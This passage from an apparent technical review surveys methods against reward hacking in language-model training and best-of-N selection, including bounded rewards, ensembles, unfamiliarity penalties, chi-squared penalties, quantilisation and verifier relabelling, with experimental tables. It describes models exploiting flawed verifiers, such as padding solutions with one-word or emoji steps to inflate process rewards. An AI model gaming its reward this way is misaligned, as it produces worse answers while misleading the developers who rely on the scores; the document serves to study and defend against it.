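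A deliberate hard clip also changes best-of-N, because it creates ties. The table shows the effect of breaking these ties at random for the hypothetical verifier with a defect in its top 1% of scores.

| Share of answers tied at the top | True reward at large N |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| 2% | 0.45 |
| 5% | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.64 |

Without ties, this verifier's best result was 0.685, at N = 9. Tying the top 10% does slightly better and removes the need to find the right N. If the verifier had no defect, the same ties would lower the limit from 0.81 to 0.78, so in this example the ties lose at most 3 points.

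Strictly increasing functions can also change the result if the developer applies them to several scores before adding them. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one answer beats the helpfulness and harmlessness references with a probability of 0.9 each, and another beats them with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have the same sum because the second answer's extreme score makes up for its mediocre one. The sum of log-sigmoids is higher for the balanced answer because it equals the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, and that product is 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the other. In tests with up to 191 candidates, summing log-sigmoids selected better answers than a weighted sum of raw scores.

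### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared a centred sigmoid with seven other methods. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), averages over M reference answers from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}\big).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the average probability that the new answer beats a reference. The default was ten references, but one worked about as well.

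For the main comparison, they trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts, with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.005). The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the trained model's answers, comparing them with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, and grading them on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

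| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to running mean ± 1 standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Average of five reward models' weights (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
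| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Two methods that change how the reward model is trained, including the one from *ODIN*, also had win rates of 0%.

Clipping may still be useful, even though this clipped reward failed. Its ceiling followed the running average, so it probably rose as the model's scores rose. In separate runs with a fixed ceiling, Fu and colleagues found that a lower ceiling reduced reward hacking.

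The log-sigmoid did much worse here than in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, which used other models and a range of KL penalties. A penalty as weak as 0.005 is a severe test for any reward that keeps rising with the score. In the three-answer example, the exact optimum at this β consists almost entirely of exploits, even with the sigmoid. PAR's success therefore suggests that it works mainly by slowing training as the reward nears its maximum. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of beating the reference, so it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.16 at p = 0.8 and 0.01 at p = 0.99.

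This slowdown was also useful because the reward model's predicted preference tracked the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3 only up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rate stayed high with PAR but fell with WARM and with minimum–maximum rescaling. They acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that a developer can stop training at a wider range of steps and still get a good model.

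The benefit also depended on the model and the training algorithm. On a second dataset, PPO with raw scores led to reward hacking in Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, and the win rates of the two larger models collapsed. PAR prevented this in all three. Qwen3-4B showed no collapse with either reward. Under GRPO, the win rate of Llama3.1-8B fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and to 62% with PAR. Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw scores (84%) than with PAR (81%).

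All these win rates come from model judges, which may share errors with the reward model. As a check, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers by hand. They preferred the trained model's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the 68.5% from the judge, GPT-5-nano. They agreed with the judge on about three quarters of the pairs.

### Bounds set by a rule

A ceiling can't separate good answers from exploits when the verifier scores both highly, but a second source of information can. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, let a rule-based maths checker set the range of possible rewards and use a reward model only within that range. Their method, called HERO, first splits the answers to a prompt into those the rule accepts and those it rejects. Within each group, it rescales the reward model's scores to a value v between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest). The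 reward is then

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -a + 2a\,v & \text{if the rule rejects the answer,}\\ (1-b) + 2b\,v & \text{if the rule accepts it.}\end{cases}$$

With a = b = 0.05, rejected answers receive between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A wrong answer that the rule rejects therefore receives at most 0.05, however highly the reward model scores it, but one that the rule accepts receives at least 0.95. The method therefore needs a rule that rarely accepts wrong answers. On 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to check, the best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and 68.4% of correct ones.

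Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 problems. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy on benchmarks with easily checked answers, followed by accuracy on benchmarks that need a model to judge the answers.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Rule only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4%, 54.6% | 58.3%, 57.1% | 62.0%, 66.3% |
| Hard to check | 55.1%, 53.7% | 47.4%, 54.2% | 56.8%, 56.5% |
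| Mixed | 55.1%, 54.0% | 56.1%, 58.9% | 58.8%, 64.1% |

HERO had the highest average in every setting. A narrow range worked best for easily checked problems. Raising the width from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered accuracy on those benchmarks from 62.0% to 59.4%. For mixed problems, a width of 0.1 was better than either. Grading only the rejected answers helped more than grading only the accepted ones, possibly because some rejected answers were correct or nearly so. These figures do not show how much reward hacking the bounds prevented, because HERO also gives the model information that neither baseline has.

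### What the bound has to cover

Bounding the wrong quantity can leave the reward open to hacking. A process reward model may score each step of a solution between 0 and 1, but the total has no limit if the model being trained can add steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found this when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on such scores plus a reward for the correct final answer. The model learned to add pointless steps, some of them only a single word or emoji. One solution to a simple number-sequence problem received a total reward of about 146.

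Clip and Delta are two proposed remedies for reward hacking. Clip replaces the score s_k of step k with min(s_k − η, 0), so each step's reward is zero or negative. Delta replaces it with the difference s_k − s_{k+1}, except that the second-to-last step keeps its score and the last step gets zero. The rewards for all steps therefore add up to the score of the first step.

Suppose a solution has three useful steps scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.93, and the model adds two useless ones scored 0.20 and 0.12. With plain addition, the useless steps raise the total from 2.88 to 3.20. With Clip and η = 0.5, they lower it from 0 to −0.68. With Delta, the total is 0.98 with or without them.

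| Reward for training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Plus raw step scores, after one pass | 11.2% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Plus step scores with both | 31.4% |

The two mechanisms prevented the damage, but even together they added less than a point to the result from rewarding correct answers alone. Standardising the step scores did not prevent the damage, and accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five.

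Similarly, bounding each answer's reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the average does not. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, extreme exploits in one answer in 100,000 raised the average score from 1.5 to 16.5 while barely increasing the KL divergence. If the objective applies the sigmoid to the average score, these exploits raise it from 0.82 to almost 1, its maximum, so improving the other answers can barely raise it further. If it applies the sigmoid to each answer's score and then averages, the same exploits raise it by at most 0.00001.

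### Thresholds, saturation and group normalisation

A threshold that admits few wrong answers may reject many correct ones. Tao and colleagues measured this trade-off for the reward model AceMath-7B-RM on the same 750 answers.

| Threshold | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 67.7% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 72.7% |
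| 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 76.6% |
| 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 78.5% |

Even at the highest threshold, more than a fifth of accepted answers are wrong. A pass-or-fail reward gives every accepted answer full marks, including those that scored just above the threshold.

If the ceiling is low, the model soon reaches it. Once all answers to a prompt earn the maximum reward, the model can no longer learn from that prompt. This happened in most steps with one of the verifiers that Arunkumar and colleagues tested. A developer can raise the ceiling as the model improves, but should first check that answers scoring just above the old ceiling really are better.

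GRPO complicates both choices because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. A group of eight from the three-answer example might contain six ordinary answers, one good answer and one exploit. With raw scores, the exploit has an advantage of 2.56 and the good answer only 0.28. Clipping at 2 gives both an advantage of 1.73, which is about six times the good answer's original advantage but only a third less than the exploit's.

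Normalisation can also undo much of what a sigmoid does. Suppose four answers score 6, 7, 8 and 9 points above the reference. The sigmoid shrinks the gap between the best and worst from 3 points to 0.002, so the top answer should gain almost nothing over the others. Dividing by the standard deviation stretches the gap again and gives the top answer an advantage of 0.91, compared with 1.34 for raw scores. This may be one reason why PAR helped less under GRPO. Fu and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that PPO trains a separate network, the critic, to predict rewards, and extreme rewards make this harder. GRPO has no critic to destabilise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that GRPO uses the group's average instead.

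The narrow ranges in HERO are vulnerable to the same effect. If the rule rejects all eight answers and the reward model strongly prefers one, that answer might earn 0.05 and the others about −0.05. Standard GRPO would then give the preferred answer an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if the rule had accepted only that answer. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation would keep the advantage below 0.1.

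## Conservative objectives, ensembles and limits on search

Clipping treats all high scores alike, so a confident false positive can still receive close to the maximum reward. A conservative objective discounts a high score when there is little evidence for it. That evidence can be agreement from other verifiers or the answer's similarity to answers the verifier scores reliably. A developer can also leave the scores unchanged and limit how far selection or training departs from the starting model, so that rare answers with inflated scores cannot dominate the output.

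### Lower bounds from an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of verifiers that score the same answers. If an answer's scores have mean m and standard deviation s, two common conservative rewards are

$$m - k\,s \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_j S_j,$$

where k sets the degree of caution. The table applies them to invented scores from five verifiers.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | k = 1 | k = 2 | Minimum |
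|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct answer | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Wrong, fools one verifier | 9.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 2.2 | −1.2 | −4.6 | 0.3 |
| Wrong, fools all five | 4.2, 4.1, 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Excellent but unusual | 4.5, 3.5, 3.0, 2.5, 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Under the plain mean, the answer that fools one verifier beats the ordinary correct answer, while both lower bounds rank the correct answer higher. Neither bound helps against the answer that fools all five, because the verifiers agree about it. Caution can also favor a worse answer. In the last row, with k = 2 or the minimum, the ordinary answer beats a better one that the verifiers disagree about.

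Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero, so the developer must put the verifiers on a common scale before combining their scores. Otherwise the minimum score may come from the verifier with the lowest offset every time.

Taking the minimum also changes the tail of the errors. Suppose the five errors are independent and each exceeds t with probability proportional to t⁻³. The mean of the five keeps the exponent 3, because one extreme error is enough to raise it. The minimum exceeds t only if all five errors do, which gives an exponent of 15. This tail is still heavy, so best-of-N eventually loses its advantage, but more slowly. The factor N^(−1/ν) from the earlier analysis is 0.66 at N = 512 for ν = 15, compared with 0.13 for ν = 3. If the five verifiers make identical errors, the exponent stays at 3 and the ensemble doesn't help.

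Taking the minimum score across an ensemble also increases false rejections. If each of five verifiers independently gives a low score to 10% of correct answers, the minimum is low for 41% of them.

Two studies from 2023 tested this approach. Coste and colleagues extended the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues to ensembles, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels. Conservative combinations nearly eliminated the fall in gold score under best-of-N and reduced it under reinforcement learning, where adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Eisenstein and colleagues were more cautious, concluding in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles whose verifiers differed from the start of pre-training worked better than those whose verifiers differed only in fine-tuning. But some exploits survived because every member made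 the same mistake, as in the third row of the table.

The test by Fu and colleagues described earlier fits this pattern, since averaging five reward models delayed the fall in win rate but did not prevent it.

### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

A developer with only one verifier can estimate its uncertainty from how unfamiliar an answer looks. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network P to predict the reward model's internal activations T on ordinary answers from the answering model. This requires prompts but no correctness labels. The prediction error should be small for familiar answers and larger for strange ones, so they subtract it from the score:

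$$S_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = S(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

They tested this with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a reward model called OASST. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K training questions, so the other two benchmarks test whether the penalty transfers. Each cell gives accuracy at N = 512, followed by the highest accuracy at any N.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
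|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5%, 79.3% | 8.5%, 11.5% | 1.7%, 17.3% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3%, 81.3% | 11.9%, 13.6% | 22.1%, 22.9% |
| Both | 81.1%, 82.6% | 10.1%, 12.3% | 11.0%, 18.5% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points, and accuracy fell 1.5 points from its peak instead of 7.7. But the penalty alone did nearly as well as the penalty and reward model combined, so most of the gain came from preferring typical answers. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked best. A developer would need labels to discover this, because the penalty does not indicate when the reward model has become useless.

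When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's activations with those of a random network, the best accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for their own design in the same test. Using a predictor with about half the prediction error gave 80.2%, compared with 82.2% for a simpler one, probably because the more accurate predictor also predicted the activations of unusual answers well.

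In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a laundry problem first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer also ignored the required format for the final number, so a simple format check might have caught it. A confident false positive in ordinary wording is harder to catch. For example, the cable-package solution described earlier, which overlooked the word "each", would probably look familiar to the predictor.

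### Soft best-of-N and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-N changes the selection rule instead of the score. It draws N answers and picks answer i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{S_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S_j/T}}.$$

In soft best-of-N, a temperature T near zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very high one gives a random choice. As N grows at a fixed T, the result approaches the exact solution of KL-penalised training with β = T. The effect of a given T depends on the scale of the scores, unless the developer replaces them with ranks.

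HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the setting with the highest true reward. It takes a sample of answers with known true rewards and converts their proxy scores to quantiles u. For plain best-of-N, it then looks for the N at which the derivative of the expected true reward is zero:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0.$$

For soft best-of-N applied to quantiles, the condition for the best temperature is that u and the true reward have zero covariance among the selected answers. If the covariance is positive, a lower temperature would help, and if it is negative, selection is already too greedy.

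The same procedure tunes Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-N in which N is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. Best-of-Poisson closely approximates KL-penalised training, so a developer can use it to compare penalty strengths without training a model for each one.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the three rules with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They used a learned gold model's scores as the true reward. The proxies were 44-million-parameter reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference labels from the gold model, with either none or 25% of the labels flipped. Tuning kept each rule near its peak true reward when reward hacking appeared, but picking an answer at random was best when the proxy was misleading from the start.

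HedgeTune needs reliable labels from the same kind of prompts and answers it will be used on. It also assumes that the true reward has at most one peak, which does not always hold. It can only find the best compromise. For the verifier with a defect in its top 1% of scores, it would recommend N = 9, which would leave the top 1% as bad as before.

### What a chi-squared penalty changes

A KL penalty can fail under heavy-tailed scores because it charges only for the logarithm of an answer's increase in probability. The chi-squared divergence charges for the square of the relative change:

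$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

In the earlier example of catastrophic Goodhart, the KL divergence fell almost to zero as the threshold for an extreme score rose from 100 to a million, while the chi-squared divergence rose from about 10,000 to 100 million.

This follows from a general limit. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores of the starting model's answers, the average score can rise by at most σ√χ². In the example σ is 0.87, so a model with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can gain at most 0.87. The limit requires a finite variance. If the share of answers scoring above t fell only as t^(−1.5), the variance would be infinite, and the same construction would again raise the average score with almost no divergence.

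Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use this divergence in *Correlated Proxies* (2025), where they define reward hacking in terms of a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference model but stops doing so under optimisation. The connection between correlation and chi-squared divergence is easy to derive. Rescale the proxy score S and the true reward R so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's answers, and let ρ > 0 be their correlation. The part of S that R does not explain linearly has variance 1 − ρ², so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

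$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[S] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Best-of-N has a chi-squared divergence of (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), which grows roughly as N/2, while its KL divergence grows only as log N. If answers' ranks have a 0.9 correlation with the true reward, the bound guarantees that best-of-4 beats the starting model by at least 0.61 standard deviations. The guarantee disappears by about N = 29. Best-of-64 may still do well, but a correlation of 0.9 does not rule out that it does worse than the starting model.

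The exact solution of an objective with a chi-squared penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{S(y) - c}{2\beta}\right),$$

where the cutoff c makes the probabilities sum to one. Above the cutoff, the multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The difference is large in the example from the discussion of clipping, where ordinary answers, good answers and exploits score 0, 2 and 8 and have starting probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%.

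| Penalty | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 1 | 19% | 16% | 65% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.5 | 71% | 28% | 0.9% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.01 | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.003 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No KL penalty gave more than 26% good answers on these raw scores. The chi-squared penalty reached 96% and gave more than 90% for every β between 0.05 and 0.1. But it only postpones the failure, because the exploit still has the highest score and dominates the answers when the penalty is weak enough.

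### Inference-Time Pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the chi-squared penalty without training. Their method, Inference-Time Pessimism, uses rejection sampling, which draws answers from the starting model and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its multiplier. If the largest multiplier is M, accepting an answer takes about M draws on average. In the example above with β = 0.1, M is about 40, so 200 draws almost always include an accepted answer. Drawing thousands more hardly changes the output distribution, so the method does not deteriorate as N grows.

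Huang and colleagues also prove a limit for every selection rule. It depends on coverage, which measures how often the starting model already gives the answers that an ideal model would give:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

If the ideal model π* chooses evenly among the best 1% of the starting model's answers, C is 100. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the starting model's answers. For any selection rule and any C of at least 16 that the starting model allows, there is a true reward and a reward model for which the rule falls short of π* by at least ¼ε√C. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.125, so even a small average error can lead to a substantial loss in the worst case, whatever the selection rule.

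They prove that Inference-Time Pessimism achieves the best possible dependence on ε and C. Best-of-N achieves it only with a well-chosen N and a stricter form of coverage, in which no ideal answer is too rare under the starting model. In their tests on GSM8K with the OASST reward model and several answering models, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew. With Inference-Time Pessimism, accuracy never fell, and the proxy score stopped rising once N was large enough. Inference-Time Pessimism also beat best-of-N's best result in several of their wider tests.

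The developer has to choose β before using the method, and the best value depends on the size of the reward model's errors, which is usually unknown. Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative, and observe that in the published results it seldom beats best-of-N with the optimal N. But their main comparison doesn't include the method, so it doesn't show whether their own penalty works better on the same answers.

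### Best-of-Tails

A fixed degree of caution may suit some prompts and not others. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust it for each prompt. After scaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1, they draw N answers and pick one with a probability proportional to

$$\left[1 + (\alpha-1)\frac{S}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

As α approaches 1, this weighting becomes the exponential weighting of soft best-of-N. At α = 2, the weight is linear in the score, as in Inference-Time Pessimism. With λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 1 gets 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.8 times under the linear rule.

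To set α, they apply the Hill estimator to each score's distance from the maximum of 1, using the K highest scores and the next one down:

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-S_{(K+1)}}{1-S_{(i)}}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}.$$

Suppose K = 3 and κ₀ = 0.1. If the top scores are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 and the next is 0.80, κ̂ is 1.46 and α is 1.94, so selection is cautious. If the top scores are 0.33, 0.32 and 0.31 and the next is 0.30, κ̂ is 0.03 and α is 1.23, so selection is greedier.

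Hsu and colleagues call the first case a heavy tail, meaning that many answers score close to the maximum. This differs from the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier. They reason that stricter selection then adds little to the proxy score, so the verifier's errors matter more. When high scores are rare, finding them requires strong weighting.

One study compared best-of-N, soft best-of-N, Inference-Time Pessimism and Best-of-Tails on the same answers, which makes it the most direct test of these methods. It used up to 1,024 answers per prompt, drawn from a pool of 4,096. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH and multiple-choice questions in maths and chemistry, with three answering models and four reward models. At large N, best-of-N and soft best-of-N tended to lose true reward while the proxy score kept rising. Inference-Time Pessimism avoided this loss but its true reward levelled off early, while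 Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak without falling. The same pattern appeared on general instructions, where another reward model supplied the true reward.

The early levelling-off may not be typical of chi-squared penalties. The exact solution has a cutoff c, which can exclude mediocre answers. The linear weight in *Best-of-Tails* has no cutoff, so an answer scoring 1 never gets more than twice the weight of an answer scoring 0.5, however small λ is. If the experiments used the weights as written, they tested a rule that favours high-scoring answers less strongly than a chi-squared penalty can.

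Best-of-Tails needs no correctness labels to estimate the tail, but it needs the maximum possible score, a value for λ and a typical κ̂ from other prompts to serve as κ₀. κ̂ can be noisy with fewer than about 50 answers. Gui and colleagues could not include the method in their test on 65 pairs of task and reward model because the data lacked the maximum scores. They left out Inference-Time Pessimism because the data also lacked the probabilities that the answering models assigned to their answers.

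The estimate also can't show whether the top answers are correct. A heavy tail may come from correct answers, a possibility that Yano and colleagues also raise, and the method is then needlessly cautious. It can also make the opposite mistake and select fairly greedily when a rare exploit has by far the highest score. For example, if one of the 32 highest-scoring answers is an exploit that scores 0.8, and the other 31 and the next answer down all score 0.2, then κ̂ is only 0.04 and, with κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.3.

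### Quantilisation

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the top fraction q of the starting model's answers, ranked by proxy score, instead of searching for the single best answer. In practice, a developer can draw many answers and choose one at random from the top fraction q. When N is large and best-of-N breaks ties at random, the hard clip described earlier has the same effect.

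Quantilisation makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the starting model, which limits the damage from errors nobody has found. If the starting model does something harmful once in 100,000 answers, quantilisation with q = 0.1 does it at most once in 10,000, however highly the verifier scores it. Because this limit is relative to the starting model's rate of harm, it gives little protection when that rate is already high.

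In the example with three kinds of answer, q = 0.1 gives 99% good answers and 1% exploits, which is better than any chi-squared penalty achieves. With q = 0.01 the share of exploits is 10%, and with q = 0.001 every answer is an exploit. The developer therefore needs some idea of how common good answers and confident false positives are to choose q.

Best-of-N has a similar limit, since it makes no answer more than N times as likely. Among methods with that limit, quantilisation gives the highest average proxy score. For example, best-of-20 gives an average score quantile of 0.952, compared with 0.975 for a random choice from the top 5%.

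### The price when the verifier is sound

All these limits lose some true reward if the verifier is better than the developer fears. The table compares the rules using the invented verifier with the 1% defect. Each rule has its best setting for the defective verifier and keeps that setting for the version without the defect. All the rules use ranks, and the last three assume an unlimited number of draws.

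| Rule | True reward with the defect | True reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, N = 256 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-N, N = 9 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Soft best-of-N, T = 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.017 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Random choice from the top 15% | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Without the defect, unlimited selection would reach 0.81, and each cautious rule would score roughly 5 or 6 points lower. With the defect, the cautious rules score more than 50 points higher than best-of-256. The differences between the cautious rules are much smaller than the benefit of using any of them. This agrees with the near-tie between budget caps and soft best-of-N that Gui and colleagues measured on real reward models. However, choosing all these settings required knowing the true calibration curve. A developer without labels could easily choose one that is far too strict or too loose.

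Choosing at random from the top 15% of answers loses much more accuracy on hard problems, where correct answers are rare. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and the verifier always ranks correct answers first. Best-of-N with N = 5,000 would return a correct answer more than 99% of the time. A random choice from the top 15% would do so only 0.7% of the time, because it can make a correct answer at most 6.7 times as likely as in a single try.

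## Correcting the verifier where its scores are highest

Cautious selection limits the damage from unreliable high scores, but it can't make the verifier better at recognising good answers. For the invented verifier with a defect in its top 1% of scores, the best cautious rule reached a true reward of 0.71. If the developer corrected the verifier so that it ranked those bad answers last, plain best-of-N would approach 0.80 as N grew.

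Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, use a simple model to calculate what extra accuracy is worth. If the score and the true reward are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, the expected true reward of best-of-N, in standard deviations above average, is

$$\rho\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_N)\big],$$

where the Z's are independent standard normal draws. A verifier with ρ = 0.5 needs nearly 3,000 draws to match what a perfect verifier achieves with 16. The true reward never falls with N in this model, so the formula leaves out the further benefit of removing a bad top band.

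### The relabelling loop

A developer can correct the top of the score range by repeating five steps:

1. Generate many answers with the model that the verifier will be used on.
2. Score them with the current verifier and take the highest-scoring ones.
3. Check those answers by a sounder method, such as running the code or asking an expert.
4. Add the checked answers and their labels to the verifier's training data.
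5. Retrain the verifier, then start again with fresh answers.

Random labelling usually misses the high-scoring answers that matter here. Suppose the developer can check 32 of 512 answers. If they choose at random, the chance that at least one comes from the top 1% of scores is only 28%. If they check the 32 highest-scoring answers, about five come from the top 1%.

One round of labeling and retraining is seldom enough, because removing one weakness can expose another. Suppose correct answers score 6, and three kinds of wrong answer score 9, 8 and 7. The first round of labels covers mostly the answers that score 9. Once retraining has lowered their scores, the answers that score 8 are the highest, and the developer needs at least two more rounds. Retraining also changes the scores of answers that nobody has checked, and some of those scores may rise, so the developer has to test each new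 verifier on fresh answers.

### A test on tiny programs

Reddy and Karmakar tested the loop on 60 programming tasks where a computer can calculate the true reward exactly. Each program is a short sequence of operations chosen from six: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. The true reward is the share of eight test inputs for which the program gives the right output. For each task, they fitted a linear verifier to 1,000 random programs. The verifier's only inputs are the program's length and the counts of each operation and each pair of neighbouring operations.

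Randomly chosen programs had an average true reward of 0.079. When the verifier chose among N programs, the true reward peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.104 at N = 2,048, while the proxy score kept rising. Running every program and keeping the best raised the true reward steadily with N, to 0.831 at N = 2,048.

They then ran the relabelling loop for ten rounds, executing the verifier's 32 highest-scoring programs out of 512 in each round. The drift, or average gap between the score and the true reward of the selected programs, fell 26%, from 0.101 to 0.075. The true reward of the top-scoring program rose from 0.154 to 0.306, whereas with a fixed verifier it fell from 0.154 to 0.125.

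The setting is small and artificial. There are only about 46,000 possible programs, the verifier can't represent what a program does, and each task has its own verifier. Running 32 programs per round reveals their true rewards, so a developer with a single task could return the best program tested. Relabelling is useful in practice when the corrected verifier then scores many answers that nobody checks.

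Results were more mixed in a larger test with ten operations and about ten billion possible programs, for which Reddy and Karmakar fixed their success criteria in advance. True reward levelled off instead of falling with the simple verifier, and was still rising at N = 4,096 with a stronger one. Relabelling helped both verifiers. After 12 rounds, true reward for the simple verifier was 0.312 with relabelling and 0.180 without it, and for the stronger verifier it was 0.358 with relabelling and 0.272 without it.

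### Where targeted labels stop helping

Labels on top-scoring programs were also much more informative than labels on random programs. In the larger test, 300 labels on top-scoring programs improved selection more than 3,000 random labels did. Labelling the programs on which several verifiers disagreed most was barely better than labelling at random, so the benefit came from checking the programs that selection would return.

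The advantage of targeted labels disappeared on real code. Reddy and Karmakar trained a single verifier on many short Python problems from MBPP and tested it on other problems. They measured selection as the true reward of the program the verifier chose divided by the true reward of the best available program, averaged over a range of N. With 720 labels, the average was 0.147 for targeted labels and 0.170 for random ones. An equal mixture of the two did no better than targeted labels alone. They suspect that targeted labels correct the scores of selected answers but worsen the ranking of others, though they have not tested this. Relabelling still raised the true reward of the verifier's selections from zero to 0.153. However, a developer can't assume that labels from some prompts will correct the verifier on others.

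The correction must also use more than the score. Reddy and Karmakar adjusted a language-model judge's scores to match test results, using a curve that kept the scores in the same order. This reduced the average error on new problems by 30%, but it could not improve best-of-N, which depends only on ranks. The judge's scores were too low on average, so the adjustment raised most of them, including those of bad programs whose scores were already too high. For the most overrated programs, the gap between score and true reward grew from 0.52 to 0.76.

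Showing the judge a list of its past mistakes made its scores less accurate. A small trained model that combined the judge's score with features of the code reduced the drift from 0.352 to 0.146. It did not lead to better selections, but there was little room for improvement, because the judge's top choice was already perfect on 34 of the 40 problems.

### Retraining during reinforcement learning

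In reinforcement learning, the verifier has to score answers that change as the model trains. Reddy and Karmakar trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MBPP for 400 steps with GRPO in four runs, each with a different source of reward. Three runs used the same simple verifier. They kept it fixed in one and refitted it every 25 steps in the other two, using new labels for 10% of recent answers. In the fourth run, they rewarded test results directly.

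| Source of reward | Final proxy score | Final true reward | Highest true reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed verifier | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Verifier refitted on a language model's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Verifier refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results for every answer | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

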